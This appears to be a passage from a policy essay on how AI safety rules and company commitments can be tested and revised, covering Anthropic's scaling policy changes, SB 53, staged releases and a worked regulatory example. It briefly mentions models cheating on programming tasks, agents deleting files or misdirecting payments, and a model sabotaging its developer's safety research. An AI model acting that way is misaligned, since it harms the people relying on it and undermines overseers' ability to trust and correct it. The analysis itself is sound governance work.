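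Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The promise first had a large effect in May 2025, when Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model would give people with basic training substantial help in making biological weapons, but it could not rule this out. The commitment worked in this case because Anthropic did not wait for conclusive evidence.

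But version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the model's release, also narrowed the required security standard to exclude some threats from insiders. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether Anthropic was correcting an unrealistic requirement or making the requirement easier to meet in time.

The next threshold, whether a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, was harder to measure. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. The employees knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

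Less than three weeks after that release, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 and gave the difficulty of measurement as one reason. Its models now passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Slower studies often finished after more capable models had come out.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not provide the required safeguards. The new policy relies on regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. The first major revision came 13 months after the original policy.

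The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. Mowshowitz still preferred this to keeping the commitments on paper and quietly breaking them.

Anthropic kept its commitment to add safeguards to a product it could still sell, but dropped its commitment to pause before it ever had to pause, so nobody will find out whether it would have. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors made no similar promises, and a threshold that nobody can measure doesn't help anyone decide. Still, perhaps a company can bind itself only to measures it can afford, in which case governments have to impose the expensive ones.

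A commitment can also fail because its wording is vague. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework, but according to the group, OpenAI released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

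SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Developers can still weaken these frameworks, but they must publish any important change and their reasons for it within 30 days, which at least leaves a record. A better commitment would also specify what happens when test results are inconclusive. For example, a company could promise to treat a model as over the threshold if the company hasn't shown within 60 days that the model is below it.

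### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date forces legislators to look at a rule again even if nobody is complaining about it. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would not have caught the fault that the Hugging Face hack exposed, and the state had to start a separate review.

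Since 1977, US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air pollution limits at least every five years. In 1997 the EPA set its first limit for fine particles, at an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry disputed the evidence, which rested largely on two studies. The government therefore planned to finish another review by 2002, before requiring most controls, and paid for more research in the meantime. An independent team reanalysed the two studies and confirmed their main results. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

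The 1997 plan worked because the government paid to gather the evidence the review would need. But the review due in 2002 wasn't finished until 2006, and campaigners have repeatedly had to sue the EPA to make it meet its deadlines. Reviews also give opponents another chance to challenge a rule. In November 2025, under a new president, the agency asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

Five years between reviews would be too long for most AI rules. If AI models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, they would double more than 16 times in that period.

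An expiry clause is stronger, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. This guards against a useless rule surviving because nobody gets round to repealing it. However, the rule may expire before its effects can show. In 1994 the United States banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years, but people could keep and sell the millions they already had. The ban expired in September 2004. Researchers who evaluated it for the Justice Department that year concluded that it was too early to judge its effect on gun crime, because the old magazines were still in circulation.

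The EU's AI Act also exempts many systems already on the market. If it had a ten-year expiry clause, legislators might face the same choice with the same lack of evidence. An expiry date should come after the rule is expected to show results, with enough time in between to study them.

### Making the results easier to read

A company that releases a model in stages can stop if an early stage goes badly. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, watching for misuse at each step. It found no strong evidence of misuse and released the largest version. This evidence was useful, but it could not show whether the caution had prevented misuse or had been unnecessary.

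Developers can learn more from each stage of a release when more people take part. If 10,000 people use a model and none comes to harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, up to 150,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 could still be harmed. A staged release is therefore good at catching common faults, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, but much worse at catching rare faults or harms that take longer to appear than the stage lasts. It also works only if the company can still withdraw the model.

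In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The AI Act requires every EU country to provide one. Britain's financial regulator opened an early and much-copied sandbox in 2016, and economists later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This suggests that investors valued the sandbox, but it is weak evidence about whether the regulator learned to write better rules or whether customers were safer. Sandboxes are also voluntary, so companies with something to hide may stay away.

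Phased introduction can give much clearer results. When Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school in the late 1990s, it could not afford to start everywhere at once. It randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to receive payments from 1998, and families in the other 186 waited about a year and a half. Enrolment in secondary school rose by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points among girls in the first group. Because the villages were chosen at random, a good harvest or a new road was unlikely to explain the difference.

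The government lost its comparison group when the second group of villages joined. The gap between the groups' start dates therefore has to be longer than the delay before the effect shows. Some AI rules are also hard to phase in. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a rule that applies to half of its customers may change the product for all of them. Rules for the organisations that use AI are easier to phase in. New York could have required a randomly chosen half of its employers to publish audits a year before the others, and then compared whom the two halves hired.

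### Predictions recorded in advance

When a result fits several explanations, people tend to choose the one that suits them. Writing down in advance what they expect makes this harder.

Medicine has some evidence for this. Around 2000, researchers running large American trials of heart treatments began to register in advance which outcome they would use to judge success. Of 30 large trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Before registration, researchers could measure several outcomes and emphasise the one that came out best. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments for heart disease had also improved, which made further gains harder to find.

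An alignment laboratory could do the same before training its next model. It might predict that a technique will halve the rate at which the new model cheats on programming tasks, and specify which tasks it will use. It would also need to train a copy without the technique for comparison, which is expensive for a frontier model. But it could apply the technique only in the last stage of training, so that both copies share the expensive earlier stages.

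Predictions also help with slow research, as long as they are about results. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals in its safety roadmap by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on improving its safeguards. It could have done both without making any model safer. A more informative goal would name a fault that researchers can't detect today and a date by which they expect to detect it.

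People will probably make easy predictions, which is the usual complaint. But readers can at least see that a prediction is easy, and a critic can publish a harder one.

### How often should a rule change?

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, that rules should change quickly in response to new information, and that the level of risk that triggers action should suit a system in which harm can spread.

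They suggest that regulators may have to rely on automated oversight, despite its faults, because people can't check every place where a widely used system runs. They also argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as the interim results of a safety test. When harm spreads, they reason, delay multiplies the damage, while the drawbacks of acting early often only add up.

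Suppose a regulator suspects a fault and can require an extra safeguard that costs $10 million. A real fault will do $20 million of damage if the regulator acts now and $160 million if it waits a year. Acting now would avoid $140 million of damage, so it is worthwhile if the fault has more than about a 7% chance of being real. If waiting would only double the damage to $40 million, the chance would have to be above 50%. The argument for acting on weak evidence therefore depends on knowing how far the harm will spread, and the evidence for that may be weak too.

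The demand for quick changes is the most doubtful. Companies find it hard to plan when rules keep changing, as they did while the EU was postponing its deadlines. Every revision also gives lobbyists an opportunity to influence the rules. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, then asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training, but to define serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the hack, but it would not seem to cover a model that sabotages its own developer's safety research. OpenAI knows more than almost anyone about what went wrong, but it also has an interest in which incidents the law covers.

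Revising rules often can also amplify swings. If a rule takes two years to show its effect and the regulator tightens it every six months, the regulator will have tightened it three times before seeing what the first version did.

These objections apply only to changing rules often. A regulator could still collect reports every month and revise a rule only after its effects have had time to show. For emergencies, it would need a separate power, such as the power to suspend use of a system for 90 days, after which the suspension would end unless the regulator renewed it. The regulator could then act early on weak evidence without leaving a mistake in place for years.

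### A rule that people can learn from

Suppose a regulator is worried about companies whose AI agents delete important files or pay the wrong people. It proposes requiring a person to approve any action an agent can't undo. Two hundred similar companies use such agents, and each has about four costly incidents a year.

The regulator chooses 100 of the companies at random to start in January 2028, and the others start in July 2029. Before the rule begins, the regulator publishes the following plan.

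| Element | In this case | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | 30% fewer incidents than in the companies that start later. A drop of less than 10% counts as failure | Treating any result as a success |
| Date | The end of 2028, with a decision by March 2029 | Giving up too early, or waiting forever for the effect to arrive |
| Early indicator | After three months, staff catch at least 60% of the harmless mistakes that inspectors plant among the requests | Waiting a year to discover that people approve everything |
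| Comparison group | The 100 companies that start later | Crediting the rule for an improvement with another cause |
| Measures not yet in effect | Insurers will require spending limits on agents from July 2029 and expect these to prevent 30% of incidents | Adding more rules because earlier ones haven't worked yet |

If the rule works as expected, the first group will have about 280 incidents in 2028 and the second about 400. If the rule did nothing and incidents happen independently, there would still be roughly a 7% chance that the first group had at least 10% fewer incidents than the second. The regulator could lower that chance by including more companies.

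Suppose the regulator wants to halve the number of incidents. In March 2029 it sees a drop of only 30% and feels pressure to add another rule. But the insurers' limits have yet to take effect. If they prevent 30% of the remaining incidents, 49% of the original number will be left (0.7 × 0.7), so the regulator will reach its target without doing anything more. Most players in the Beer Distribution Game failed to make this kind of calculation.

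The early indicator can show that the rule is failing but not that it is working, because staff might catch most of the planted mistakes and still miss the real ones, which may be harder to spot. The regulator should also count incidents from insurance claims or bank records, since companies under the rule may keep better logs and so appear to have more incidents. If software makers respond to the rule by adding an approval step for every customer, the second group will improve too, and the rule will look less effective than it is.

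The plan works only if there are hundreds of incidents to count. If the regulator were trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, both groups would almost certainly have none, whether or not the rule worked. The regulator could still plant mistakes and see whether people caught them.
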